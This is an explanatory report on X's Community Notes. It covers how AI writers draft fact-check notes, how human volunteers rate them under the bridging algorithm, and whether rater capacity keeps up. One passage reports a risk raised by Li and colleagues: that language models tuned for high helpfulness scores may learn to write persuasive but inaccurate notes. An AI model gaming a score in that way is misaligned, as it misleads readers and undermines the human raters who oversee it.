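# Can human raters keep up with AI-written fact-checks? Rating capacity and reviewer overload

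## How Community Notes are written, rated and shown

Community Notes is a fact-checking programme on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes, with links to sources, that correct a post or add context to it. Other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm uses their ratings to select which notes X shows under posts. It selects a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. No editor at X makes that decision, and the company publishes the algorithm and its data so that anyone can audit the results.

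The programme began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a description of the system by the team that runs it. For more than four years, people submitted every note. On 1 July 2025, X announced the AI Note Writer API, which lets developers connect language models that draft and submit notes automatically. In the announcement, reproduced in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), X wrote "Humans still in charge". X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. By June 2026, one AI writer, the Community Writer run by X's own Community Notes team, accounted for 41% of all proposed notes.

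AI accounts write a large share of draft notes but cannot rate them, so volunteers do all the rating. Whether the volunteers can keep up is an open question. It matters beyond X because Meta, TikTok (under the name Footnotes) and YouTube have introduced or tested similar programmes. Like X, Meta publishes a note only if people who have disagreed in the past agree on it, according to its *Community Notes* page.

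### From a request to a draft

Users who doubt a post can request a note without being contributors to the programme. In the 2024 pilot of this feature, X displayed requests on a post once there were at least five, or one for every 25,000 views if that came to more. A post with 500,000 views would therefore have needed 20. The requests then stayed visible for 24 hours to contributors with Top Writer status, which writers earn with their earlier notes. Only 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 had this status. According to *Request a Note* (2025), the feature is meant to give ordinary users a part in moderation and to steer writers to posts that probably need a note. *The Effects of Request Alerts on the Diversity and Visibility* (Gong and Wu, 2026) identified 318 top writers who had repeatedly seen these request alerts, and collected 54,874 English notes by this group, written with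 and without an alert.

AI writers find posts by another route. Their software calls X's API and receives a feed of posts that are eligible for a note. A post can enter a feed because users request a note or because they show doubt indirectly, for example by replying to ask Grok, X's chatbot, "is this true?" There are four feeds, and those that require less evidence of doubt include many more posts and include them sooner. Miller and colleagues found that the median post in the largest feed was about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the smallest.

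Both people and AI accounts can write notes. A new human contributor must first rate other people's notes, and can start writing when those ratings match the verdicts that the notes eventually receive. An AI account must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes and then stay within a daily quota. The checks require that a note's links work, that its text is not abusive, and that it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Several writers can propose notes on the same post.

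X has also tested "collaborative notes", which mix human and AI writing. When a contributor requests a note, an AI also drafts one. Contributors can then rate the draft or suggest improvements, and its text can change in response, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

### What raters do

The division of labour follows a proposal by Li, De and colleagues (2025), a group of academics and members of X's team, in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argued that people and language models should both write notes, that all notes should enter one rating pool, and that only people should rate them. In their view, public trust in the programme depends much more on who evaluates the notes than on who drafts them. No note reaches the public without human ratings. Purple text on the rating form identifies a note from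 the API as AI-generated, and the same scoring code processes ratings of AI and human notes. X promised that AI notes would be "held to the same standard as human notes" in an announcement quoted in PC Gamer's *X's latest terrible idea allows AI chatbots to propose Community Notes*.

A rater reads the post and the note, then marks the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The rater can add tags that give reasons, such as "Incorrect information" or "Argumentative or biased language". One tag means the post did not need a note, which is a judgement on the post more than on the note.

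Rating a note "not helpful" can take less effort than rating it "helpful". Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, point out that a rater can justify "not helpful" by naming one obvious flaw, whereas a well-founded "helpful" usually requires opening the sources and checking that they support the claim. They offer this as a possible reason why negative ratings became more common in 2022. The explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture, because they did not observe raters at work.

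Some ratings do not count toward a note's score. In the version of the scoring code that Bertani and colleagues studied, a rater had to submit at least ten ratings before any of them affected a note, and a filter removed raters whose ratings diverged systematically from the consensus.

### The bridging algorithm

At first the programme used a form of majority rule. In Bertani and colleagues' reconstruction, a note passed if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful and failed if 29% or fewer did. Contributors tended to approve notes by people on their own political side, so a large enough faction could publish what it liked. On 28 February 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Twitter explained that year that a note's score depends on how many raters approve and whether they seem to come from different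 perspectives.

Nobody tells the algorithm what those perspectives are. It infers them from past ratings, with a model that predicts each rating as a sum:

**rᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ**

Here rᵤₙ is the rating that rater u gives to note n, expressed as a number. μ is raters' general tendency to mark notes helpful, and iᵤ is this rater's leniency. fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis of viewpoint. Their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways, so it captures the approval or disapproval that comes from taking sides. The last term, iₙ, is the note intercept, and the verdict depends mainly on it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes it as the note's helpfulness beyond what raters' viewpoints and leniency explain, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026)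 uses it as the helpfulness score.

The axis is whatever dimension best separates people who rate differently. It often looks like left against right, but Bertani and colleagues caution against reading it as a measure of ideology.

The algorithm searches for the values that minimize the squared errors in reproducing the known ratings, plus a penalty on large values. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 on the intercepts and 0.03 on the viewpoint factors. Because it is five times as heavy on iₙ as on fₙ, the fit attributes most of a note's approval to viewpoint where viewpoint can account for it.

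A small calculation with two hypothetical camps of raters shows the effect. Camp A is at +1 on the axis and camp B is at −1. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ + iᵤ equals 0.5 for everybody, and each note is fitted on its own with the penalties just given.

| Ratings | Share approving | Viewpoint factor fₙ | Helpfulness score iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from A, all helpful | 100% | 0.42 | 0.08 |
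| 45 from A, all helpful; 5 from B, all not helpful | 90% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 from A and 5 from B, all helpful | 100% | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The note with 90% approval would have passed easily under majority rule. Reproducing its ratings in the model requires 0.5 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 for camp A and 0.5 + iₙ − fₙ = 0 for camp B. Adding the two equations gives a score of iₙ = 0. Another 400 supporters from camp A would not change the equations or the score, but if the five raters from camp B changed their minds, the score would rise to 0.50.

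The case is slightly different when only camp A has rated a note. Any split of the approval between iₙ and fₙ would fit those ratings equally well, so the penalty determines the split and assigns nearly all of the approval to viewpoint. The real system estimates every rater and every note together, and its numbers are messier, but the same logic applies. A note can therefore have plenty of ratings and still lack the few from the other camp that would decide its outcome.

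### Three statuses

X publishes a note when its helpfulness score reaches 0.40. The note then gets the status "Currently Rated Helpful" (CRH), or Helpful for short, and appears under the post for everyone. It loses that status only if its score drops below 0.39. A note that raters have clearly rejected becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful" (CRNH), or Not Helpful; Bertani and colleagues use a score of −0.08 or lower as the cut-off. All other notes keep their starting status, "Needs More Ratings" (NMR), or Undecided.

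The official name of that third status is a little misleading. Notes that nobody has looked at do need more ratings, but the status also covers a note with 45 supporters and five opponents, which needs ratings from different kinds of raters.

In practice, a note also needs at least 10 ratings to reach Helpful status and at least 5 to reach Not Helpful status, Miller and colleagues report. They call these effective minimums because they describe how the scoring works out and are not two simple quotas. The minimums arise partly because the penalty pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

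Every note that meets the standard for Helpful status waits another 30 minutes for more ratings before it appears, under a rule that X clarified in its documentation in March 2025. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a separate statistical model predicts that the note will soon lose that status. The model can only delay a note, and the bridging algorithm still determines the final status.

The score measures approval across viewpoints, not accuracy. The two have gone together fairly well so far, at least on one subject. In a 2024 study that Miller and colleagues cite, Allen and colleagues checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, and notes by language models that developers have tuned to win approval may not be as accurate.

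It is also uncertain whether bridging produced better notes than majority rule. Bertani and colleagues had ten independent evaluators judge 160 notes, half from before the change and half from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). It is clearer that the new algorithm left a larger share of notes Undecided, because it requires broader agreement.

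### Why speed matters

A note that reaches Helpful status slows the spread of a misleading post. A 2025 study by Slaughter and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that reposts dropped by 46% after a note appeared. Another study that Miller and colleagues cite, by Chuai and colleagues, found that notes reduced spread by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds of the author deleting the post.

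These effects begin only when the note appears, and by then most of the audience may have already seen the post. On X, half of a post's reposts happen within about 6 hours, while notes have appeared on average 26 hours after the post, according to figures that Bertani and colleagues collect from earlier research. If the remaining reposts halved every 6 hours, only about 5% would be left at hour 26, and a note that cut them by 46% would prevent about 2% of the total. The same note at hour 6 would prevent 23%. This estimate is crude, because many posts probably circulate for longer than it assumes and some notes appeared much earlier than the average. Still, the difference is large enough to explain why X wanted faster writers.

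AI has made drafting faster. The Community Writer proposed the first note on 60% of the posts where it and at least one other writer proposed notes, excluding notes it later deleted. Like other writers' notes, its notes then wait for ratings from both camps and for the 30-minute hold.

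## Why faster drafting makes rating the limit

Faster drafting does not shorten the time a note waits for ratings, because X lets only people rate notes. Li and colleagues give the reasoning for that rule in their proposal, published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in September 2025.

They describe professional fact-checking as slow, limited in scale and distrusted by large parts of the public. They argue that Community Notes avoids that distrust because people with different viewpoints judge the notes. If that is right, a platform can let language models draft notes and keep the public's trust, but letting them rate notes as well would remove the human judgment that people trusted. The limit on rating therefore comes from a choice to keep it human. Developers can add as many AI writers as they can pay for and X will admit, while the supply of ratings depends on how much time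 volunteers are willing to give.

Li and colleagues assert, without testing the claim, that trust depends on the evaluators. The text of a note may matter too. A 2024 study by Drolsbach and colleagues, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that people trusted fact-checks more when a note addressed the particular post than when a generic flag marked it as misinformation. Someone convinced by a good explanation may not care much who rated it.

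### Four risks

Li and colleagues list four risks of their proposal. One is that AI writers could overwhelm raters with notes, or spread their attention so thinly that the most important notes get too little of it. They write that choosing posts carefully would help, but that the number of posts that deserve a note could still be very large. Another risk is that models trained to earn high helpfulness scores may learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. They also warn that human writers may lose interest once machines do most of the writing, and that AI notes may converge on one bland, inoffensive style.

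The last three risks also affect the supply of ratings. Raters need longer to find an error in a polished, well-sourced note than in a clumsy one. Li and colleagues suggest that losing writers might indirectly reduce the number of raters. And if five AI accounts propose nearly the same note on a post, raters may spend five times the effort to settle one question. Li and colleagues also call raters' limited capacity a potential "critical bottleneck", and several of their proposed remedies are meant to relieve it.

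They also claim that their system preserves human oversight because people judge all notes. Overload would make that claim false, since some notes would receive few ratings or none. It would still be true that people had judged every note the public sees. That would keep unexamined notes off the site, but it would not ensure that people consider every good note.

### Supply and demand

A note needs about 10 ratings to reach Helpful status, so if volunteers supply R ratings a day, at most about R/10 notes a day can get enough ratings. With 24,000 ratings a day, the limit is about 2,400 notes, however many writers submit.

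How close a platform gets to the ceiling depends on how raters spread their ratings across notes. The table below shows the effect of tripling N from 1,000 to 3,000 while R stays at 24,000. In the uneven cases, 80% of all ratings go to notes on a few viral posts.

| How ratings are spread | Notes a day | Ratings per note | Notes with at least 10 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 1,000 | 24 | 1,000 |
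| Evenly | 3,000 | 8 | 0 |
| Mostly on 100 viral-post notes | 1,000 | 192 for those, 5.3 for the rest | 100 |
| Mostly on 100 viral-post notes | 3,000 | 192 for those, 1.7 for the rest | 100 |
| Mostly on 300 viral-post notes | 3,000 | 64 for those, 1.8 for the rest | 300 |

When raters spread their ratings evenly, every note gets more than twice the ratings it needs at 1,000 notes a day, but at 3,000 every note is two short and none has a chance of publication. Uneven attention wastes many ratings on notes that already have plenty, but those notes can still get enough when the number of drafts rises. If all the extra drafts concern obscure posts, the number of notes with a chance of publication stays at 100, and none of the additional 2,000 is among them. If the extra drafts cover viral posts in the same proportion as before, the number with a chance triples, because notes on viral posts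 had ratings to spare.

Ratings on X are spread unevenly across notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* found that human-written notes had an average of 75.6 raters but a median of 23. AI-written notes had an average of 33.1 and a median of 12, and collaborative notes had an average of 25.7 and a median of 5. All three averages are well above the floor of 10 raters, but the median AI-written note was only just above it, and at least half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer.

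In total, ratings have been plentiful. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, analysed 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, or about 123 ratings per note. If those ratings had been spread evenly, the number of notes could have grown twelvefold before the average fell to 10. Even so, Miller and colleagues found that 54% of Undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings in June 2026. The shortage is mostly due to uneven distribution, and some of it reflects contributors' choices. They may write notes on posts that hardly anyone sees, and they may decline to rate notes that they do not find helpful.

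X also deliberately concentrates raters' attention on certain posts. Contributors have a tab of up to 10 posts whose notes could use their ratings, and X sends some contributors alerts. According to an older copy of the documentation, Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking*, the selection favours recent posts that X expects to attract many likes and reposts. It also favours notes that early raters liked and notes by authors with a good record, and it leaves out notes that already have many ratings. This is a sensible use of scarce attention, because a note on a widely seen post informs more people. But when a writer without a record adds a correct note to an obscure post, that note is less likely to get a verdict.

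The R in the model should also be smaller than the raw count of ratings. Community Notes explains in its documentation on contributor scores that it gives more weight to people who are good at identifying notes that people with different viewpoints will find helpful. Ratings from others may therefore add little or nothing. The smaller camp can also determine the limit, because the bridging algorithm depends on agreement between camps. Suppose a note needs five ratings from each of two camps, and one camp supplies only a fifth of the 24,000 ratings. The total would suggest enough ratings for 2,400 notes, but the smaller camp's 4,800 ratings are enough for only 960, even if more volunteers join the larger camp.

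A better scoring method could score notes as accurately with fewer ratings. After accounting for viewpoint, the standard model gives every rater equal influence on a note's score. Goyal and colleagues give more influence to raters whose judgements, apart from their viewpoint, track the quality that the model infers from everyone's ratings. On high-traffic notes, their version matched the standard model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. A similar saving would lower a minimum of 10 ratings to between six and eight. But most notes that lack ratings are not high-traffic, so the result may not apply where it would help most.

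### Why few ratings lower a score

The floor of 10 is connected to the way the bridging algorithm calculates the helpfulness score. Take one note with n ratings. From each rating, subtract what the model attributes to raters' general tendency to approve, to this rater's leniency and to viewpoint. Call the remainders d₁ to dₙ. The algorithm looks for a score s that fits these remainders while keeping s itself small. With everything else held fixed, it minimizes

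**(d₁ − s)² + … + (dₙ − s)² + λs²**

where λ is the weight of the penalty on large scores. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

**s = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / (n + λ) = n / (n + λ) × average remainder**

Each new rating adds a term to the sum of errors, but the penalty is counted only once. The penalty therefore holds the score down when there are few ratings and has little effect once many have accumulated.

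Suppose λ is 2.5. Ratings are counted as in the earlier example of the two camps, and the model again predicts a rating of 0.5 from every rater before accounting for the note. Both camps approve of the note equally, so viewpoint doesn't explain the ratings. A note needs a score of 0.40 to appear.

| Ratings (n) | n / (n + 2.5) | Score if the average rating is 1.00 | Score if the average rating is 0.95 |
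|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

A note that everyone likes needs 10 ratings to reach the threshold, while one with slightly lower approval needs 20. A shortage of ratings therefore does the most harm to good notes that not everyone likes, which probably include many notes on political subjects.

Bad notes benefit too, because having few ratings pulls a negative score towards zero. But the rejection cut-off that Bertani and colleagues use, −0.08, is much closer to zero than 0.40 is, which may help explain why five ratings can be enough to reject a note.

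Goyal and colleagues give the same formula for the standard model, and add that the exact solution adjusts the score and the note's viewpoint factor together. A note rated mostly by one camp can therefore score lower than the formula implies. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) also describes a fixed penalty that pulls the score towards zero, and a signal from the ratings that grows with the number of ratings.

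The form matches X's published method, but the size of the effect is less certain. If λ were simply the published weight of 0.15, the score of a note with five ratings would fall by only 3%, far too little to produce a floor of 10. The actual strength of the pull depends on how the code scales errors against penalties, and other scoring rules may contribute to the floor, so 2.5 is not an estimate of X's setting.

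Some evidence suggests that notes with few ratings are less likely to reach Helpful status. Li and Bakker recalculated the scores of notes in their study using only ratings from people who had rated every note on the same post, which left about eight ratings per note. In the recalculation, 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes reached Helpful status, compared with 13% and 18% in the full sample. Li and Bakker attribute the low rates to the smaller number of ratings, but the recalculation also covered fewer posts, so having fewer ratings may not explain the entire drop.

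### Four results of overload

"Overload" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most direct result is that notes stay undecided. The sign of this is a growing number of notes with fewer than 10 ratings. Notes that have plenty of ratings but stay undecided because opposing camps of raters disagree are a separate problem.

Raters' attention can also be diluted without any note falling below the floor. Suppose an important note used to receive 12 ratings an hour and now receives four, because raters have more notes to choose from. It now needs two and a half hours to collect 10 ratings instead of 50 minutes. The note may still reach Helpful status and be recorded as a success, but because so many reposts come in the first hours, the 100-minute delay means more people will have seen the post without it.

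Careless approval is harder to detect, because it can look like an increase in capacity. A volunteer with 20 minutes a day can rate four notes if checking the sources takes five minutes per note. The same person can rate 20 by reading only the notes and trusting the links. A platform that counts ratings would record a fivefold increase in R and might conclude that its raters were keeping up. The extra ratings would be weak evidence of accuracy, and they would favour the persuasive but wrong notes that Li and colleagues worry about.

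Finally, volunteers may leave, which would lower R and leave more work for those who stay. Miller and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that raters find it satisfying when a note they rated later appears on X, and that this may keep them in the programme. If so, having many notes that never get a verdict would discourage raters.

The evidence on note writers is better. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found that 40% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still contributing a year later. The share fell to 34% for people who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% for those who started in the second half. The fall from 40% to 34% happened before X admitted AI writers, so competition from AI writers cannot explain it.

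They also examined whether having a note published keeps authors writing. Among first-time authors, they compared those whose note scored just above 0.40, the threshold for publication, with those whose note scored just below it. Chance largely determines which of these notes get published, so a difference in the authors' later activity would suggest that publication had an effect. They found no clear effect, which counts somewhat against the idea that undecided notes drive people away. But raters may have different reasons to stay or leave than writers do, and there are many more of them. About 40,000 people write a note in a given month, while 605,000 write or rate one.

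### What happens to a draft that nobody checks

The system's default, meaning what it does with a draft when nobody decides on it, strongly affects which of these results comes first. X keeps unrated drafts hidden, and Meta follows the same principle. Other organisations let a draft through unless a reviewer stops it.

Suppose a team can examine 100 drafts a day and never misses an error. Writers submit 300 drafts in a day, of which 30 are wrong, and the team examines 100 at random. It finds 10 wrong drafts and approves the other 90. If unexamined drafts stay hidden, the public sees 90 notes, all correct, but misses another 180 correct ones. If unexamined drafts are published, the public sees 290 notes, of which 20 are wrong. Overload therefore keeps correct notes from the public under the first default and lets unchecked notes through under the second, which is in effect rubber-stamping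 even if no reviewer has been careless.

Many workplaces fall in between. A person must approve every draft before it goes out, but also has to clear the queue by the end of the day. With three times as many drafts, each one gets a third of the time, and approving is often the quickest way to finish. Although the formal rule resembles X's, the reviewer faces practical pressure like that in a system where drafts pass automatically.

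Raters on X have no queue to clear. They can ignore a note without penalty, and a single careless approval cannot publish one, so undecided notes are the more likely early sign of overload there. Needing more than one approval gives less protection if many raters are careless in the same way. Ten people who all trust a neutral tone and a respectable-looking link check much less than ten people who open the link, and the bridging algorithm cannot detect the difference when both camps make the same mistake.

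When a proposed note goes unrated, the misleading post stays on the site without a correction, and readers cannot tell whether it has no note because it is accurate or because nobody rated one.

### More notes, same error rate

Even if the raters keep up, handling three times as many notes as carefully as before, X will still publish more wrong notes.

Suppose writers submit 1,000 notes, of which 800 are accurate and 200 are wrong, and raters approve 12% of the accurate notes and 2% of the wrong ones. X publishes 96 accurate notes and 4 wrong ones. With 3,000 notes of the same quality and the same approval rates, it publishes 288 accurate notes and 12 wrong ones. The error rate among published notes remains 4%, but readers encounter three times as many errors and useful corrections.

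Miller and colleagues report that the number of Helpful notes published each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Allen and colleagues found that 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were accurate. If that rate applied to every subject and stayed constant, an increase from 100 to 186 Helpful notes a day would raise the number of wrong ones from three to between five and six. Whether readers are better off depends on how much harm a wrong note does compared with the good a correct one does. Wrong notes may be unusually harmful because agreement across viewpoints gives them authority.

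A fixed supply of ratings would also limit these errors. If R allows only 100 notes a day to reach Helpful status, at most 100 wrong notes a day can get through, however many are drafted. If the error rate stays constant, extra drafts don't increase the number of wrong notes. Relaxing the limit by recruiting more raters, lowering the floor or making each rating quicker lets through more corrections but also more mistakes.

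The error rate also stays constant only if the share of wrong drafts does. If that share doubled to 40%, 3,000 submissions would contain 1,800 accurate notes and 1,200 wrong ones. Raters who approved each kind at the same rate as before would approve 216 accurate notes and 24 wrong ones, so 10% of published notes would be wrong instead of 4%. If AI writers made fewer errors than people do, the rate would fall.

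## What public records show about notes that never get a verdict

X publishes its notes, ratings and status histories, so real counts can replace some of these hypothetical numbers. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025, when AI accounts began writing, to 23 March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of the notes (7.4%), and people wrote the rest.

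| Status in March 2026 | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Not Helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Undecided | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Too new to have a status | 8.2% | 7.4% |

AI notes reached the public twice as often as human notes, but about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes had no verdict.

AI accounts can only write notes that call a post misleading, while humans use 17.6% of their notes to defend a post as not misleading. Even if none of those human notes reached Helpful status, only 10.9% of the remaining human notes would have done so, so this difference explains little of the gap. The choice of posts may explain more, because AI accounts work from feeds of posts that users already doubt. Li and Bakker found the opposite ranking in their field test, with human notes ahead.

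### A backlog older than AI writers

The backlog predates AI writers. Wirtschafter and Majumder's *Future Challenges for Online, Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023) found that 7% of 52,000 notes had reached Helpful status. The rate was 4% before Twitter expanded the programme in late 2022 and 12.5% afterwards. Later counts are close to the 12.5% figure. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found 88.5% of notes Undecided, and Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* puts the visible share of 2.18 million notes at 10.9%. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, put the Undecided share at 88% in October 2026 and described it as fairly stable over three years.

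Some of these notes never reached many people. Wirtschafter and Majumder found one on a 2015 post by Theranos, a healthcare company that US regulators charged with fraud in 2018. When they wrote, Twitter stopped taking ratings on a note after two weeks, so a note that few contributors saw in that time stayed Undecided permanently.

The volume of AI writing changed far more than the Undecided share did. In autumn 2025, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to a Tow Center analysis reported by CJR. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, put the AI share of Helpful notes at 11% in December and about 18% in early January. It found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By September, six accounts, all run by X, wrote 55% of them, according to DiResta.

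Most of this growth came after Purnell's data end. Purnell expected AI accounts to write perhaps 10% to 20% of all notes by mid-2026, but X's Community Writer alone wrote 41% of them in June. During the period studied, AI accounts wrote at most an eighth of the monthly drafts, so the study cannot show how raters coped with the larger load.

The share of notes that stay Undecided has held steady at 88%, which is some evidence that raters absorbed the extra drafts. If they had been unable to, the share should have risen. A steady share is consistent with the extra drafts covering popular posts in the same proportion as before and using surplus ratings on those posts. But the share is a blunt measure, because the number of Undecided notes still grows with the total number of notes.

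The success rate of AI notes may have fallen. DiResta found that about 9% of notes from the accounts X runs reach Helpful status, counting deleted notes. That is half the rate Purnell found for AI notes and about the same as the rate for human notes. The two studies may treat deleted notes differently, so part of the drop could be an artefact. The drop could also mean that AI writers covered the easiest posts first.

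### Enough ratings in total

Volunteers gave the notes in Purnell's sample 33.6 million ratings, an average of 79 per note. The downloaded file held 35.5 million ratings, including some that the study did not match to AI or human notes. The monthly counts of human notes add up to about 440,000, not the 392,451 used elsewhere in the study, and the discrepancy is unexplained. With the larger number, the average falls to 71 ratings per note, still about seven times the minimum of 10.

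Raters submitted about 165,000 ratings a day (R in the supply model). At 10 ratings per note, that would cover 16,500 notes a day. Writers submitted somewhat over 2,000, so by this simple measure there were enough raters.

But many of those ratings could not have helped a waiting note, because contributors can keep rating a note after it is displayed, when its audience is much larger. Ratings also concentrate on popular posts. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of how viewpoints divide Community Notes raters, found that a note's chance of publication rises steeply with the number of ratings it receives. Some of that relationship probably exists because publication brings more ratings. The study also found that ratings per note differ several-fold between language communities, and volunteers cannot relieve a shortage in a language they don't read.

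Purnell argues that AI notes use raters' time about three times as efficiently as human notes. AI notes received 304 ratings for every note that reached Helpful status, while human notes received 908. The difference arises because AI notes reached Helpful status twice as often and received a third fewer ratings each on average (55 against 81). The higher success rate is a real advantage, but the smaller number of ratings per note may only mean that fewer contributors saw the posts.

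Purnell also credits AI writers with wasting fewer ratings on notes that raters reject. This accounts for almost none of the difference, because rejected notes took only 2.4% of the ratings on AI notes and 3.4% of those on human notes. Nearly all ratings went to notes that appeared or stayed Undecided.

People rate notes on posts that they happen to see or that X shows them. X cannot move ratings from a note about a football transfer to one about a local election, so 304 more ratings would not necessarily produce one more correction.

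### Too few ratings or too little agreement

By Purnell's count, disagreement among raters holds back about twice as many AI notes as a lack of ratings. Of the 22,499 Undecided AI notes, the study classes 7,040 (31%) as under-reviewed. It attributes the other 15,459 (69%) to a filter labelled FIRM_REJECT, which it describes as flagging notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint.

The division is not entirely clear because the study describes the filter inconsistently. According to the introduction, a flagged note could still advance if raters with other viewpoints supported it, but according to the results section, more ratings could not help it advance. In one passage the flag means that only one side rated the note, and in another it means that a sizeable minority opposed it.

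If 30 people from camp A like a note and nobody from camp B has looked at it, the note lacks ratings from camp B. If 10 people from camp B have read and rejected it, more ratings will probably confirm the split. Purnell's figures do not separate these two cases, so the 7,040 notes are better read as a minimum for the number that lacked the ratings they needed.

Miller and colleagues found that 54% of Undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings, which is compatible with Purnell's 31%. An Undecided note with six ratings, all from one camp, would count toward the 54%, and Purnell's filter might also have flagged it as polarised. The two studies also cover different months, and the 54% includes human notes.

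A shortage of ratings is thus a large part of the problem, but so is real disagreement. In Purnell's data, only 5.7% of human notes on political subjects reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of all human notes. AI notes show a proportionally smaller drop, from 18.0% overall to 15.8% on politics and 13.2% on war and conflict. Political posts on X have plenty of viewers, so too few ratings probably don't explain these lower rates.

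According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, about 69% of notes belong to cases in which note authors also disagree with each other over whether the post is misleading. Authors mostly agreed in the programme's early days, when there were few of them.

In an extreme case from the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, a false claim that candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes spread widely on X. Contributors wrote fifty notes against it, and none appeared. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, attributes this to raters who could not agree on verifiable facts. A claim that popular should have drawn plenty of raters, although fifty notes would also have divided their attention. Another note, whether written by a person or an AI, would hardly have helped.

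A note can lose its verdict as more ratings come in. To measure speed, Purnell counted 7,423 AI notes that had left Undecided status at least once, but only 6,391 had a verdict when the study's data ended. Probably about one in seven AI notes that received a verdict later lost it. The same comparison for human notes gives about one in five.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* examined notes that X displayed and then withdrew. Ratings of these notes became more polarised after they appeared. When the study recalculated the scores without ratings from people it classed as dissimilar in viewpoint, the scores of withdrawn notes rose substantially, while those of notes that had stayed up fell slightly. For the withdrawn notes, additional ratings had revealed or created a disagreement that the first raters did not show.

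### The verdict success rate

Purnell introduces the "verdict success rate", which is meant to measure the quality of notes regardless of how many ratings they get. It is the number of Helpful notes divided by the total number of Helpful and Not Helpful notes, so it excludes undecided notes. The rate is 88.8% for AI notes (5,673 of 6,391) and 68.5% for human notes (35,118 of 51,248).

The study then applies each AI writer's rate to that writer's under-reviewed notes. Purnell projects that if all 7,040 received enough ratings, 6,193 more would reach Helpful status. That would slightly more than double the number of AI notes on display and raise their display rate from 18.0% to 37.7%.

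The projection is probably much too high, though Purnell calls it conservative. It assumes that every note with enough ratings gets a verdict, when most do not. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes and each receives 50 ratings. Raters approve eight, reject one and disagree along camp lines about the other 91, which get no verdict. The writer's verdict success rate is 89% (eight of nine), but a new note by this writer with as many ratings would have only about an 8% chance of appearing.

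A fairer estimate includes the notes that raters could not agree on. In Purnell's figures, 5,673 AI notes were Helpful, 718 were Not Helpful and 15,459 were stopped by the polarisation filter, so 26% of these 21,850 notes were Helpful. For comparison, in Miller and colleagues' data on human notes with at least 10 ratings or a verdict, 10.4% were Helpful, 9.0% were Not Helpful and about 81% had no verdict.

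| Notes used as the comparison | Share that reached Helpful status | Extra notes expected from 7,040 |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes with a verdict, as in Purnell's projection | 88% | 6,193 |
| AI notes with a verdict or stopped by the filter | 26% | about 1,830 |
| Human notes with 10 or more ratings or a verdict | 10.4% | about 730 |

The 26% could be too low. If the filter had already tested the 7,040 notes and found no split, they would have a better chance than AI notes in general. But many may have had too few ratings for any split to show. Either way, a gain of one or two thousand notes seems more plausible than six thousand. That would still be worthwhile, since 1,830 more notes would increase the number of AI notes on display by almost a third.

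All these estimates assume that the neglected notes resemble the ones that raters examined, but there is evidence that they do not. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) compared posts by how hard their claims are to check. Contributors wrote as many notes on difficult posts as on easy ones, but each extra point of difficulty went with about 6.5 fewer ratings per post, about five of them "helpful" ratings. The fall in "not helpful" ratings was small enough to be due to chance. Raters mostly skipped the notes on difficult claims rather than rejecting them.

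Those notes may also be weaker. When people did rate them, they were more likely to say that key points were missing. A note explaining a disputed medical statistic gives raters more to object to than one identifying a recycled photograph, so applying the success rate of photograph notes to statistics notes would overstate their chances. The same method could understate the chances of a neglected note on an obscure, unpolitical subject, which might win agreement easily once ten people had read it. X could settle the question by sending raters a random sample of neglected notes and recording how many pass.

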